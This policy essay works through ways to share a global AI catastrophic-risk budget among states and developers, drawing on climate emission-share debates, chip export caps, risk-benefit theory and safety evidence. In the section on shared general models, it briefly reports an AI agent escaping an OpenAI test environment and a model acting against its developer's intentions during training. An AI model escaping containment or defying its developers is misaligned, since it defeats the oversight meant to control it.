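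X would have to cut its risk from 200 units to 25, or pay for the difference. If it refused to join while the others complied, the total risk would be 235 units rather than 60. The leading nuclear powers accepted the Non-Proliferation Treaty because it let them keep their weapons. X would get no comparable concession under equal state shares.

### Equal caps, but not for allies

The United States briefly adopted a rule with equal national caps, though it exempted itself. In January 2025, the Biden administration's Commerce Department published the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, which controlled exports of advanced AI chips. Eighteen allies and partners, including Britain, Japan and Taiwan, faced no national cap. China, Russia and other countries under an American arms embargo could buy almost none of the chips. Most other countries each got the same cap for 2025–27, equal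 to about 50,000 of Nvidia's H100 chips.

The cap had several exceptions:

- A government that signed a security agreement with the United States could double its cap to about 100,000 chips.
- Orders of up to about 1,700 chips didn't count.
- A company that met American security standards could apply for its own allowance, which could reach about 320,000 chips over two years.
- Approved American cloud companies could put up to 7% of their computing power in any one capped country, but had to keep at least half of it in the United States.

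Equal caps spared American officials from judging how many chips each country deserved, and they gave weak governments the same starting point as strong ones. They were also biased towards small states, with Iceland's cap allowing one chip for every eight people and India's one for every 29,000. Ten European Union members were exempt and seventeen were not, even though they share a single market.

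The caps limited countries that wanted to build frontier AI themselves. By late 2024 the American company xAI was running about 100,000 chips in a single data centre in Memphis, twice the basic allowance for the whole of India. Because the United States and its allies had no cap, the framework did not limit the world's total computing power or the risk from it. Its purpose was to keep the most powerful AI in the United States and allied countries, and to keep chips away from China. In the four-developer example, this would be like giving Y, Z and W equal shares while X kept its 200 units.

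The framework never took full effect. In May 2025, two days before companies had to start complying, the Trump administration announced that it would rescind the rule, partly because giving dozens of countries second-tier status would have damaged relations with them. It turned instead to deals with individual governments, including the United Arab Emirates and Saudi Arabia. Such deals suit countries with money to invest or strategic importance. A country with neither may do worse by bargaining than it would have under an equal cap.

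## Should shares follow population or users?

Equal shares for states give a small country far more per person than a large one. The obvious correction is to divide the budget by population. The four-developer example has 8 billion people, so each state gets 1.25 units for every 100 million:

| State | People | Share | Risk now |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 400 million | 5 | 200 |
| Y | 1.4 billion | 17.5 | 40 |
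| Z | 200 million | 2.5 | 10 |
| W | 6 billion | 75 | 0 |

X has to cut its risk by 97.5%, Z by 75% and Y by 56%, and three-quarters of the budget goes to states with no frontier developer. With real populations, the United States would get about 4 units, China about 17 and India almost 18. Nauru would get about one seven-thousandth of a unit, though it would get as much as India if all states had equal shares.

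### Equal shares of the atmosphere

The idea of dividing shares by population comes from climate politics. In 1990 the World Resources Institute, an American research organisation, ranked India, China and Brazil among the five countries most responsible for global warming. Anil Agarwal and Sunita Narain, of the Centre for Science and Environment in Delhi, replied in 1991 with *Global Warming in an Unequal World*. Oceans and forests absorb part of what people emit, and the institute had credited each country with absorption in proportion to its emissions, so the biggest polluters got the most credit. Agarwal and Narain divided the absorption by population instead, which removed most of the responsibility assigned to India and China. They also objected to counting methane from a poor farmer's rice field in the same way as exhaust from a rich person's car.

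The Centre for Science and Environment's *Equity Primer* puts each person's entitlement on this method at 0.38 tonnes of carbon a year (about 1.4 tonnes of carbon dioxide), using the 1990 population. The primer rejects grandfathering because allowing unequal emissions per person would mean accepting "a freeze in global inequality". Mathie (2022), in *Must a Just Distribution of Emissions Shares Respect Territorial Claims*, states the underlying principle that no person has a stronger claim than any other to the atmosphere's capacity to absorb emissions.

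The philosopher Peter Singer reached the same rule in *One World* (2002), partly because of "its simplicity, hence its suitability as a political compromise" (quoted in Torpman 2020, *Isolationism and the equal per capita view*). Singer also suggested basing national shares on a forecast of future population, so that no government could get more by encouraging births. An AI budget could do the same, which would make it very hard for a state to increase its own share.

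Rich countries were unlikely to accept equal shares immediately, so Aubrey Meyer, a British campaigner, proposed "contraction and convergence". Each country starts with an entitlement equal to its current emissions. The world total then contracts, while national entitlements converge on equal amounts per person by an agreed date. According to *C&C in Garnaut Report*, an extract from an Australian climate review, India promoted the plan, and it was received favourably in Germany and Britain.

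Here is convergence over ten years in the AI example, with the total fixed at 100 units from the start:

| State | Year 0 (grandfathered) | Year 5 | Year 10 (per person) |
|---|---|---|---|
| X | 80 | 42.5 | 5 |
| Y | 16 | 16.75 | 17.5 |
| Z | 4 | 3.25 | 2.5 |
| W | 0 | 37.5 | 75 |

This gives X a concession for joining and a date on which the concession ends. The Non-Proliferation Treaty set no such date for the nuclear powers. Shrinking the total slowly is harder to defend. If it fell steadily from 250 units to 100 over the ten years, the world would bear 750 more units than if the total had been 100 from the start, which adds about a 0.75% chance of catastrophe. Taking less risk later can't undo a catastrophe that has already happened, whereas a country that emits too much carbon early can partly make up for it by emitting less later.

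*Taking stock before Copenhagen* (2009), by Germany's advisory council on global change (WBGU), limits carbon dioxide from fossil fuels to 750 billion tonnes up to 2050 and divides that among states by population, on the ground that each person should have the same emission rights. Each person then alive would get roughly 109 tonnes, or 2.7 tonnes a year for 40 years. An American emitting 18 tonnes a year would have used it up in six years. India was emitting 1.2 tonnes per person, according to Eurozine's *From carbon insolvency to climate dividends*, and could have doubled its emissions by 2030, brought them back down by 2050 and stayed within its budget. The Copenhagen climate summit adopted no such division, and the Paris Agreement of 2015 lets each country set its own target.

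### Why equalise one good on its own?

Some egalitarians think equal emission shares are a mistake. Caney (2012), in *Just Emissions*, believes in global equality but argues that it applies to everything a person has, taken together. Someone with fewer emission permits may have more of something else, and someone who depends on electric medical equipment needs more energy than a healthy neighbour. Common ownership of the atmosphere doesn't justify equal emission shares either, because fish in the open ocean, minerals on the deep seabed and satellite orbits also belong to everyone. An equal share of all these resources combined could include a small share of the atmosphere and a large share of the fish. Caney concludes that it makes no sense to seek a fair distribution of emissions alone.

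Torpman has two main replies. First, nobody can live without causing some emissions, so people can't swap that part of their share for other goods. Second, a fair overall distribution doesn't require officials to adjust each person's permits. They could hand out equal permits and correct the remaining inequality with money, which would take much less knowledge of everyone's circumstances. Negotiators would also find it easier to settle emissions alone than trade, poverty, health and emissions together.

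The first reply fails for AI, because nobody needs to risk global catastrophe to eat or keep warm. The people of W could reasonably accept fewer units in return for cheaper medicine, so Caney's objection is stronger here than it was for carbon. The second reply still works, but only if the compensation is paid. Torpman quotes Eric Posner and David Weisbach's remark that states have shown no inclination to negotiate a multilateral treaty on foreign aid. If that is so, a share of the budget may be worth more to W than a promise of compensation.

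Posner and Sunstein, in *Justice and Climate Change*, concede that equal shares per person would help poor people far more than shares based on existing emissions. But they think population is a poor guide to need, because some rich countries have many people and some poor ones have few. They would rather directly help poor nations adapt to climate change. They also warn that insisting on a principled division could prevent any agreement, which would hurt the poorest countries most.

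Other critics quoted by Torpman put the cost to rich countries at hundreds of billions of dollars. The reply is that a rich country can build clean power stations instead of buying permits. But X would have to shut down most of what A and B do to get from 200 units to 5, unless they found much safer methods very quickly. If X refused to join and everyone else complied, the total would be as high as 220 units. Feasibility is therefore the most serious objection to using this rule from the first day, and a good reason to phase it in.

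Another objection is that equal permits don't produce equal net benefits. Some countries gain much more than others from limiting global warming, because they have low coasts or depend on farming. The objection is weaker for AI, because a catastrophe that killed people across the world, or permanently ended human control over AI, would spare hardly any country, although the profits from AI are spread much less evenly than the danger.

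### Two court rulings on national shares

Courts have begun to ask governments how they arrive at their national shares of emissions. In April 2024 the European Court of Human Rights ruled for KlimaSeniorinnen, an association of older Swiss women who said that Switzerland's weak climate policy exposed them to dangerous heat. The court found a violation of the right to respect for private and family life, partly because Switzerland had not set a figure for its national emissions, through a carbon budget or otherwise. The government had argued that no established method existed for calculating one.

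The judges noted an estimate based on equal emissions per person from 2020 onward. Switzerland's share was 0.44 billion tonnes of carbon dioxide for a 67% chance of keeping warming to 1.5°C. Even with its planned cuts, the country would have used that up by around 2034. But the court didn't order Switzerland to adopt that figure, and left the government to choose its measures under the supervision of the Council of Europe.

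The International Court of Justice said in a July 2025 advisory opinion that each state's climate plan must reflect its highest possible ambition, and that all the plans together must be capable of meeting the 1.5°C goal. The standard each state must meet depends on its past emissions, level of development and circumstances. This is closer to Caney's view than to equal shares, but the court gave no formula for turning it into tonnes of emissions.

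Neither case concerned AI, but a similar duty would be useful even without an agreed rule of division. If X had to publish and justify the amount of catastrophic risk it considered its fair share, it would struggle to defend 200 units for 5% of the world's people. However, a court would have much less basis for a ruling than in the climate cases, because governments have agreed on a temperature goal but not on a limit for AI risk.

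### Does equal exposure give an equal right to impose risk?

The climate argument for per-person shares is based on dividing up the atmosphere's capacity to absorb carbon. Nothing absorbs AI risk in the same way, so a per-person rule for AI needs a different justification.

The best argument for dividing the budget by population starts from exposure. Anyone alive could die in a global catastrophe, and no one's life counts for more than anyone else's. So each person should have an equal say in how much the world risks, and a developer should need the agreement of the people it endangers. The "risk contracts" proposed in about 2016 would have worked this way. In the proposal's example, each person's allowance would be a 1.25 × 10⁻¹³ chance of catastrophe a year. This argument doesn't depend on what people need, what they own or what their country did in the past, so it avoids most of the objections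 to equal emission shares.

But people's exposure to a danger is a reason to protect them from it, and it doesn't follow that each of them may create some of it. Everyone who lives below a dam has a stake in the water level and would want a say in it, but it would be strange to give each of them a tradable right to raise it by a few millimetres.

Equal exposure therefore supports an equal vote on the size of the budget more directly than it supports equal shares of it. The two can give very different results. Suppose 60% of people want no catastrophic AI risk and 40% would allow the full 100 units. A majority vote would set the budget at zero. With individual shares, the 40% would release their 40 units of risk, which would endanger the people who refused as much as those who agreed. An individual veto over the whole risk would be stricter than a majority vote, since one refusal among 8 billion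 people would set the budget at zero.

Schuppert and Seidel (2015), in *Equality, justice and feasibility*, argue that the official rationale for the size of the German budget rests on implausible assumptions about what people may impose on others. A fair division can't make up for a total that is too high. Equal shares for people alive today also leave out those not yet born, who could lose just as much from a permanent loss of human control.

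A defender can reply that once governments have settled on a total, somebody will hold valuable permissions, and it is fairer to give that value to the people in danger than to the companies that endanger them. This is convincing as an argument about money, but a government could achieve the same thing by auctioning the permissions and paying everyone an equal part of the proceeds, although an auction would not give W the power to refuse.

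### What W could do with 75 units

W could leave its units unused. The total risk would then be 25 units, or a 1 in 4,000 chance of catastrophe a year. If X gave its 5 units to B, the developers would produce 97.5 points of benefit, compared with 336 under grandfathering. People in W would be much safer, but they would lose whatever part of the forgone benefit would have reached them.

W could also sell all its units. At the $100 million per unit assumed earlier, it would earn $7.5 billion a year, or $1.25 per person, and the total would go back up to 100 units. Eurozine warns that countries with spare carbon budgets should have to link sales to concrete plans for climate protection, so that they don't just sell "hot air". All of W's units are hot air in this sense, because W causes no risk that it could reduce in exchange.

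The price also looks low. If a catastrophe would kill one person in ten, selling 75 units would cause an average of 450,000 deaths a year in W, and W would receive less than $17,000 per death. American government agencies usually value preventing one death at more than $10 million. AI's benefits might make up part of the difference, but W would have good reason to hold out for better terms.

Lending would usually serve W better than selling. Suppose it lent 7.5 units to D and 32.5 to B for a year, and kept the other 35 unused. D could then run at its full 10 units, B at 37.5 and C at 17.5. The total would be 65 units and the benefit 320 points, so risk would be 35% lower than under grandfathering and the benefit only 5% lower. When the year ended, W could refuse to lend again to a developer that had broken its promises. A government that had sold its units for 20 years would have spent the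 money and could no longer threaten to withhold them.

W could ask mainly for things other than money, such as the right to place inspectors inside B, tests in languages that B has neglected, or cheap access for its clinics and schools. A developer can easily offer access, since serving one more clinic costs it little. Inspectors are worth more to W if they can report a problem to every government that has lent units, because a single lender might keep quiet to protect its own deal.

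This assumes that W acts as one state, but it would be well over a hundred governments, and a developer could play them off against each other. If one demanded inspectors, another might lend the same number of units for cash. They would do better to agree on minimum terms and lend through a common pool, though any one of them could gain by leaving it. A government also might not pass the money on to the people whose exposure had earned it.

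### Counting users instead of people

Shares could instead follow the number of people who use each developer's models. In the example, A and B would get 40 units each, and C and D would get 10 each. This produces a surprisingly high benefit, 390 points, because D keeps all the units it needs and B gets more than under grandfathering. But X's two companies would hold 80 units between them, the same as under grandfathering, and W would have none.

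The argument for dividing shares by number of users is that users get something in return for the risk, but people who aren't users bear it too. The rule would leave out the more than two billion people who don't use the internet, and it could count someone who uses three chatbots three times. A person in W who opened an account with A would strengthen A's claim to impose risk on neighbours who had never heard of A.

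Reach is also a poor measure of how valuable a developer's work is. A model that helps a few thousand chemists find new medicines might be worth more than an amusing chatbot with hundreds of millions of users. Serving more people can even increase the danger, because some of them will try to misuse the model.

Allocating shares by users strongly favours incumbents. A latecomer has no users until it can offer a model, and it can't offer one without a share. A company that already runs a search engine, a phone system or a messaging service could offer its model to a billion people in a week, but a safer newcomer could not. Population shares don't have this problem, since a new developer in W could ask its own government for units.

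User shares would also make developers compete harder for users. Suppose the four developers have 2 billion users in total, so 20 million users, or 1% of the market, earn one unit. If a unit is worth $100 million, each user taken from a rival is worth $5 a year to a developer, even if that user never pays. If A instead finds 20 million people who have never used AI, the total grows too, so A's share rises by only about 0.6 units, or $3 a user. The rule would therefore reward A more for taking B's customers than for reaching new people. Developers might respond by giving their models away or by designing them to be hard to stop using, which would leave less money and time for testing.

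Another problem is that companies count their own users. OpenAI has usually reported weekly users for ChatGPT, while Google has reported monthly users for Gemini, and a monthly count is always at least as high as a weekly one for the same product. If D alone switched to a method that doubled its count, its share would rise from 10 units to 18.2. A developer's count may also leave out people who use its model through another company's app.

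European regulators have already had a dispute over which users to count. The EU's Digital Services Act imposes extra duties on online platforms with at least 45 million monthly users in the EU. The fashion retailer Zalando had about 83 million, but argued that only about 31 million should count, because the law covered its sales on behalf of other sellers, not sales of its own stock. The EU's General Court rejected the argument in 2025 because Zalando couldn't show which customers had seen only its own products.

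Zalando wanted a low user count because users brought it duties. Developers competing for shares would want a high one, so a regulator would need to audit their records for duplicate accounts and automated traffic. It would also need to decide what to count. Counting accounts would favour developers that gave the most away, while counting generated words would favour wordy models. A single software agent could also account for more text overnight than thousands of people asking questions.

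## Should the risk go where it buys the most benefit?

User counts are a poor guide to how much good a developer does. A regulator could instead try to estimate that good directly and give the budget to whoever can do the most good with it. The total chance of catastrophe is the same however the regulator divides the 100 units, so on this view the best division is the one that produces the most benefit.

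### Equal benefit from the last unit

Suppose the last unit that one developer uses produces 4 points of benefit, and another developer could produce 6 points with an extra unit. Moving a unit from the first to the second adds 2 points and no risk. The regulator can keep making such moves until none of them helps. In symbols, if developer *i* produces a benefit *bᵢ*(*rᵢ*) with *rᵢ* units, the regulator maximises

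*b*₁(*r*₁) + *b*₂(*r*₂) + … , where *r*₁ + *r*₂ + … is at most 100.

At the best division, an extra unit of risk produces the same benefit, λ, for every developer that holds some units and could use more. A developer gets no units if its first would produce less than λ, and all the units it can use if the last of them would still produce more than λ.

For example, suppose two developers share 60 units of risk. The first developer's benefit per extra unit starts at 10 points and falls by 0.1 with each unit. The second's starts at 6 and falls at the same rate. Total benefit is highest when the first gets 50 units and the second gets 10, because an extra unit is then worth 5 points to either. This division produces 430 points, compared with 390 if each gets 30 units.

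The four-developer example is simpler because each developer's benefit per unit of risk stays constant. The regulator allocates risk first to D, which produces the most benefit per unit, then to B and C until the budget runs out. The table also shows a similar-sounding rule that makes each developer's share proportional to its total benefit.

| Developer | Benefit per unit | Units it can use | Share under the equal-benefit rule | Share proportional to total benefit |
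|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 2 | 120 | 0 | 28.6 |
| B | 5 | 80 | 80 | 47.6 |
| C | 3 | 40 | 10 | 14.3 |
| D | 8 | 10 | 10 | 9.5 |
| Benefit produced | | | 510 | 414 |

Trading would also achieve the 510 points, compared with 336 under grandfathering, if each developer's profit equalled its benefit to society. Here λ is 3 because one more unit in the budget would go to C.

Shares proportional to total benefit do worse because a developer's total benefit is its risk multiplied by its benefit per unit of risk. A produces 240 of the 840 points today only because it takes so much risk, so the rule partly grandfathers existing risk. It also brings back the race to build up a baseline. If A took 30 extra units of risk in the baseline year, its share would rise from 28.6 to 33.3.

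Giving A nothing would close a developer that supplies 40% of world use, and could be a mistake even by this rule's standard. A's 2 points per unit is an average. Suppose 10 of its 120 units support hospitals and produce 9 points each, while the rest produce about 1.4. The regulator should then let A keep those 10 units and take 10 from C instead, which raises the total to 570. To find such cases, the regulator needs to know how much benefit each of a developer's activities produces.

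The rule has no baseline, so in principle it treats a latecomer fairly. If a new developer in W could use 20 units at 6 points each, it would take C's 10 units and 10 of B's. But the new developer would have to prove the value of a product that doesn't exist yet, while B could point to its customers.

### Earlier attempts to weigh risk against benefit

In *Social benefit versus technological risk* (1969), the engineer Chauncey Starr argued that society finds an acceptable balance between risk and benefit by trial and error. If so, accident records should show how much risk people accept for a given benefit. Starr compared deaths with benefits for mining and several everyday activities, and suggested that acceptable risk rises with roughly the cube of the benefit, so doubling the benefit would justify about eight times the risk. People also seemed to accept about 1,000 times more risk from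 activities they chose than from those others imposed on them.

Otway and Cohen (1975), in *Revealed Preferences*, tried to reproduce these results from Starr's data. They found a power of 1.8 for voluntary activities. They found a power of about six for involuntary ones, but from only three data points, after dropping natural hazards, to which Starr had assigned no benefit. Miners' wages had seemed to support the third power, but the relationship became a straight line when Otway and Cohen subtracted the $2 an hour that miners would have earned for safe work. They noted that Starr had included proper caveats, which people who cited the numbers often left out.

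Even a reliable pattern would show only what people have put up with. For *How safe is safe enough?*, psychologists asked 76 members of the League of Women Voters, an American civic group, to judge 30 activities and technologies. The participants saw little systematic relationship between current risks and benefits, and generally thought the risks were too high.

The International Commission on Radiological Protection (ICRP) has had a principle of justification since 1977. The principle is that any decision that changes people's exposure to radiation "should do more good than harm". It requires only a positive net benefit, because the commission considers that looking for the best alternative goes beyond the job of radiation authorities.

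Justification therefore can't determine how to divide a budget, but it can show when to leave part of it unused. If a unit of risk did 2.5 points of harm, A would fail the test, while B, C and D would pass and want 130 units between them. The regulator would still have to choose among those three. If a unit did 4 points of harm, C would fail too, and the regulator should leave C's 10 units unused even if the budget allows them.

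The ICRP also limits the total dose a person may get from all regulated sources, except as a patient. It adds limits for each source, so that maximising the overall benefit doesn't leave a few people badly exposed. A similar limit would add nothing to an AI risk budget, because a global catastrophe threatens everyone and the budget already caps each person's exposure. People differ in how much they benefit, which dose limits don't address.

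### Trading growth against extinction

The economist Charles Jones (2023), in *The A.I. Dilemma*, asks how much risk of human extinction faster growth could justify. In the simplest model, each year of running an advanced AI makes everyone 10% richer and carries some chance of killing everyone. It is worth continuing as long as

chance of extinction × value of a year of life ≤ growth,

where the value of a year of life is a multiple of a year's consumption. For an average American that multiple is about six ($250,000 against $40,000). A 1% chance of extinction therefore costs the equivalent of 6% of consumption, which is less than the 10% gain. A 2% chance costs 12%, so society should stop at once. By the same formula, a full risk budget of 1 in 1,000 would have to make people permanently richer by at least 0.6% for each year they ran the risk.

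As people get richer, a year of life becomes worth more to them relative to extra spending, so eventually they should stop taking even a 1% annual risk. When they should stop depends on how quickly the benefit of extra spending falls as they get richer. If every doubling of consumption adds the same amount to well-being, they should continue for 40 years, become 55 times richer and accept a one-in-three chance of extinction. If well-being has a ceiling, they should stop much sooner. In Jones's middle case, they stop after four and a half years, 57% richer, having taken a 4% risk of extinction.

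A second model treats extinction as a single gamble at the start. In the same middle case, 10% growth justifies a risk of up to 4.9%, and even infinite consumption justifies only 7.1%. But if AI also halves the death rate, 10% growth justifies a risk of 29%. Jones explains that longer lives are "in the same units" as extinction risk and don't lose value the way extra consumption does. This suggests that a regulator dividing a risk budget should give far more weight to risk taken to save lives than to risk taken to make rich people richer.

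These models are about how much risk to take in total, and everyone in them gains and loses alike. Jones points out that poorer people should be more willing to gamble because extra income matters more to them, but that holds only if they get the income. In the middle case, someone who lives on half of average American consumption values a year of life at 2.5 times their yearly spending, so a 1% risk is as bad for them as losing 2.5% of that spending. They should accept the risk for a 10% gain, but refuse it if most of the growth went to other countries and they gained only 2%.

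The equal-benefit rule also takes each developer's risk per unit of work as given, although spending on safety could reduce it. In *How much should we spend to reduce A.I.'s existential risk?* (2025), Jones estimates the best amount to spend in 10 million simulations with different assumptions. The average is 8.1% of national income a year, but in a third of the simulations the best amount is zero, because the risk is very small or spending barely reduces it. Jones says AI companies' actions have huge effects on other people, but leaves open what policy should do about that.

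### Who gains and who bears the risk

In *Philosophical Perspectives on Risk* (2004), the philosopher Sven Ove Hansson objects to adding up everyone's benefits and risks as if they belonged to one person. A polluting factory in Sweden may benefit the country as a whole while its neighbours bear the entire health risk and get little of the money. Hansson starts from a right not to be exposed to risk by others and asks when it can be overridden. Requiring only that the risk be outweighed by a benefit to someone is too weak, because it would allow the factory. But it would be too strict to require that every risk be outweighed by a benefit to each person exposed to it, because one pedestrian could then stop all traffic.

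People can, however, exchange risks. I may expose you to my driving if you may expose me to yours, and I may live near a factory that makes your goods if you live near one that makes mine. Hansson concludes that a person may be exposed to a risk only as part of an "equitable social system for risk-taking" that works to that person's advantage. Such a system is not equitable if a lower class does all the dangerous work and ends up only slightly better off than it would be outside society.

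The people of W have little to exchange, because they impose no such risk on anyone. *How to Perform an Ethical Risk Analysis (eRA)* (Hansson, 2018) suggests identifying who is exposed to a risk, who benefits from it and who makes the decisions about it. Everyone in W is exposed and some benefit, but developers and governments elsewhere make the decisions.

A defender of the equal-benefit rule can answer that W faces the same danger however the regulator divides the 100 units, so it might as well choose the division that produces the most. This is a good answer to the charge that the rule exposes W to extra risk, but it doesn't show that W gets a fair part of the benefit. Suppose that half of the benefit from C and D reaches W, but only 5% of the benefit from A and B:

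| Division | Total benefit | Benefit reaching W |
|---|---|---|
| D 10, B 80, C 10 | 510 | 75 |
| D 10, C 40, B 50 | 450 | 112.5 |

The second division produces 12% less total benefit but gives W 50% more. It is better if a point of benefit in W counts for more than 2.6 points elsewhere. If people in W have half as much to spend as people elsewhere, a dollar is worth four times as much to them in Jones's middle case, so C should come before B. If every doubling of consumption adds the same well-being, a dollar is worth only twice as much to them, so B should come first. A regulator who just adds up dollars is still making this choice, because that method counts a dollar the same whoever gets it.

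The regulator could also choose the first division and make B compensate W, though W would again be relying on a promise.

### Claims, profits and mistakes

No developer currently gets permission to take risks by proving its benefits to a regulator, but companies do weigh benefits themselves. *Evaluating AI Providers' Frontier Safety Frameworks* quotes one company's policy of considering "both potential risks and benefits" when deciding how to develop and release models below its critical threshold. If each company's share of the risk budget depended on its own judgement of benefits, every company would have a reason to exaggerate them.

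The equal-benefit rule is very sensitive to exaggeration because it gives so much to whoever ranks highest. If A convinced the regulator that it produced 6 points per unit instead of 2, it would rank second to D and get 90 units, leaving B and C with none. The true benefit would be only 260 points, compared with 336 under grandfathering. Under proportional shares, the same false claim would give A 54.5 units and reduce the benefit from 414 to 336. So the rule that does best with perfect information can do worst with bad information, whether the error is a lie or an honest mistake.

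Honest estimates of benefit can differ a lot. Starr valued electricity at about $1,000 a year for each American by estimating how much national income would be lost without it. Otway and Cohen got about $100 using the output of the electricity, gas and sanitation industries, and didn't claim that either figure was correct. In the four-developer example, the best developer is only four times as good as the worst, so a tenfold disagreement could reverse the whole ranking.

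Charging for units would make exaggeration expensive, but companies would bid according to their expected profits. Profit leaves out most of what users gain, as the electricity figures suggest, and everything people gain from discoveries that anyone may copy. It also includes money a company earns by taking customers from a rival, which may benefit nobody else. Profit leaves out the risk as well. If a catastrophe would kill one person in ten, each unit imposes an expected loss of $4 billion a year on X's people, at $10 million per life, which is 40 times the unit's assumed price.

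Independent assessors could compare each developer's claimed benefits with its results and reduce the next share of any developer that exaggerated. That would work better for a translation service, whose benefits appear within months, than for research that may take ten years to produce a medicine. Until results are available, a cautious regulator would limit how much of the budget can be transferred based on estimates alone.

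### A medical research system and a general assistant

The rule also assumes that each use of AI has its own risk. But much of the danger from a general model may come before it has any customers. The model could act against its developer's intentions during training, or someone could steal it. In September, for example, an AI agent got out of an OpenAI test environment, where it was not serving customers.

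Consider two imaginary systems. One searches for new medicines, should save 20,000 lives a year and uses 2 units of risk. At $10 million per life, its annual benefit is $200 billion, or $100 billion per unit of risk. The other is a general assistant that uses 20 units. Its 500 million users would each pay $200 a year to keep it, so its annual benefit is $100 billion, or $5 billion per unit. The medical system therefore seems to be the obvious choice.

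That lead depends on guesses about the value of a life and the research's chance of success. If the regulator values a life at $1 million, perhaps based on what people in poorer countries could pay, the medical system produces $10 billion per unit. If the research also has only a one-in-ten chance of success, the figure falls to $1 billion and the assistant is ahead.

Comparing lives lost with lives saved avoids putting a price on life, but the result depends on how bad the catastrophe would be. If it would kill one person in ten, each unit causes an average of 8,000 deaths worldwide, so the medical system would cause an average of 16,000 deaths and save 20,000 lives. If it would kill everyone, the system would cause an average of 160,000 deaths and fail the justification test by a wide margin. Averages may not be the right comparison, however. In Jones's models, a 10% chance of extinction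 is equivalent to the certain death of 10% of people, and Jones acknowledges that many people consider extinction worse.

The estimate fails if both systems run on the same general model. Suppose building the model uses 18 units and each system then adds 2.

| Which system the regulator considers first | Assistant's benefit per unit | Medical system's benefit per unit |
|---|---|---|
| Assistant | $5 billion | $100 billion |
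| Medical system | $50 billion | $10 billion |

The 18 units are counted against whichever system comes first, so the other seems to add little risk. Changing only the order takes the medical system from twenty times better than the other system to five times worse. Splitting the 18 units between them would give a third answer, and no experiment could show which answer was right.

The regulator could first decide whether to allow the shared model by comparing its combined benefit of $300 billion with its combined risk of 22 units. It could then judge each use by the 2 units that use adds. Doctors and regulators already do something similar with radiation. According to ICRP's *Task Group 124*, they justify its use in medicine generally, then a particular procedure, then that procedure for an individual patient.

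The first decision would be all or nothing, because half a training run doesn't produce half a model, so the regulator couldn't simply rank projects by benefit per unit of risk. Suppose it had 100 units to give out and three projects to choose from. One needs 60 units and produces 6 points of benefit per unit, and the other two need 50 units each and produce 5 points per unit. If the regulator chose the first project, it would get 360 points and have too few units left for either of the others, but those two together would produce 500. The regulator would have to compare whole combinations of projects, and for each general model it would have to guess the value of uses that nobody had thought of yet.

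## Can developers earn larger shares by demonstrating safety?

The equal-benefit rule treats each developer's risk per unit of work as fixed. A regulator could try to lower that risk by giving more of the budget to developers that show they are safer.

Larger shares for safer developers seem unnecessary at first. For each 1% of today's world AI use that it supplies, A creates 3 units of risk, B creates 2, C creates 4 and D creates 1. If A and B had 40 units each, A could supply 13.3% of today's world use and B could supply 20%, so B would already gain from being safer. A could double its business by halving its risk for the same amount of use. Giving safer developers larger shares also wouldn't reduce the total risk that year, because the shares would still add up to 100 units.

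Larger shares would still move units to developers that can do more with each one, which a market might not do if rivals refuse to trade. They would also give developers a stronger reason to invest in safety.

### Three designs

The simplest design is an entry test. A developer that meets a minimum standard qualifies for a share under some other rule, and one that fails gets nothing. Suppose the standard is at most 3 units per point of use, and the regulator divides the budget equally among those that pass. C fails, D takes the 10 units it needs, and A and B get 45 each. Improving further would not raise A's share, because A already passes. If C went from 4 to 3, it would receive 30 units, worth $3 billion a year at the $100 million per unit assumed earlier, but it would have just as much reason to make its 4 look like a 3 to the regulator.

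Another design is an output benchmark, which sets each developer's share by multiplying its output by a standard rate of risk. The European Union gives free carbon allowances to manufacturers this way. According to *Free allocation in the EU emissions trading system* (López Hernández, 2026), the rate for each product is the average emissions per tonne among the most efficient tenth of plants making it. A plant that matches this rate gets all the allowances it needs for free, and a dirtier one has to buy the rest of its allowances. For hydrogen, only five plants did well enough in 2016–17 to get full coverage for 2021–25. A plant in the worst fifth can lose another 20% of its free allowances unless it has an approved plan for becoming climate-neutral.

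With only four developers, D has to represent the most efficient tenth, so the benchmark is 1 unit per point of use. That gives A and B 40 units each, and C and D 10 each. A division by users gives the same shares, because a common rate treats A's and B's output alike. If use grew by a quarter, the shares would add up to 125 units. The EU has dealt with such an excess by cutting every plant's free allowances by the same percentage, which reached 22% in 2020. To reward the most efficient plants, it now exempts those that beat the average of the best tenth, according to rules published on EUR-Lex, the EU's legal database. With that exemption, D would get its full 12.5 units and the others would take a 22% cut.

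The third design makes shares rise with measured safety. The regulator divides each developer's share of use by its risk per point, which gives 13.3 for A, 20 for B, 2.5 for C and 10 for D. It then scales these figures to add up to 100. D would get 21.8 units but needs only 10, so the other three split its surplus in proportion to their figures.

| Developer | Risk per point of use | Entry test, then equal shares | Benchmark | Shares that rise with safety |
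|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 3 | 45 | 40 | 33.5 |
| B | 2 | 45 | 40 | 50.2 |
| C | 4 | 0 | 10 | 6.3 |
| D | 1 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Points of use this allows | | 47.5 | 45.8 | 47.8 |

Grandfathering would allow 40 points of use, and the most that any division could allow is 53.3. The third design therefore allows only about two points more use than the benchmark, though it produces 417 points of benefit compared with 390. Its main advantage is that it gives developers a stronger incentive to reduce risk. If A halved its risk per point, its share would rise from 33.5 units to 48.8, and its use would almost triple, from 11.2 points to 32.5. With a fixed share, its use would only double.

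The third design would also cut C's share sharply, from 10 points of use to 1.6. State Y, with 1.4 billion people, would hold 6.3 units, while X would hold 83.7. Y would want to know who had measured C's risk and how they had done it.

### How long a clean record would have to be

The obvious evidence of safety is a record without catastrophes. Suppose a developer's true risk is *p* a year. The chance of *n* clean years in a row is (1 − *p*)ⁿ. A statistician can ask how high *p* could be while still leaving a 5% chance of such a record, which means solving

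(1 − *p*)ⁿ = 0.05.

After *n* years without a catastrophe, the 95% upper bound on a developer's yearly risk is close to 3/*n* when *n* is large. The exact bound is 26% after ten years, about 10% after 30 and about 3% after 100. D's 10 units are a risk of 1 in 10,000 a year, so D would need about 30,000 years without a catastrophe to show with 95% confidence that its risk is that low. Pooling ten such years from each of the four developers gives 40 developer-years and a bound of 7%, or more than 7,000 units each. Developers also replace their models every few months, so much of any record would describe models they no longer run.

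Tests produce evidence faster. If a model completes 30,000 test tasks without doing anything dangerous, the same formula puts its rate of dangerous acts below 1 in 10,000 tasks. But a model that carries out a billion tasks a year could still act dangerously almost 100,000 times a year at a rate below that limit. Showing a rate below one in a billion would take 3 billion test tasks without a dangerous act. Even then, the result would apply to real use only if the tests resembled it and the model behaved the same way in both.

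A regulator would have to rely on safety cases, which combine tests, audits and reasoning into an argument that the risk is below a stated level. A safety case may argue that the model can't do the harm, that safeguards would stop it, or that it is unlikely to try. None of these arguments automatically determines how large a share of the risk budget a developer should get, and assessors can disagree about how convincing each one is.

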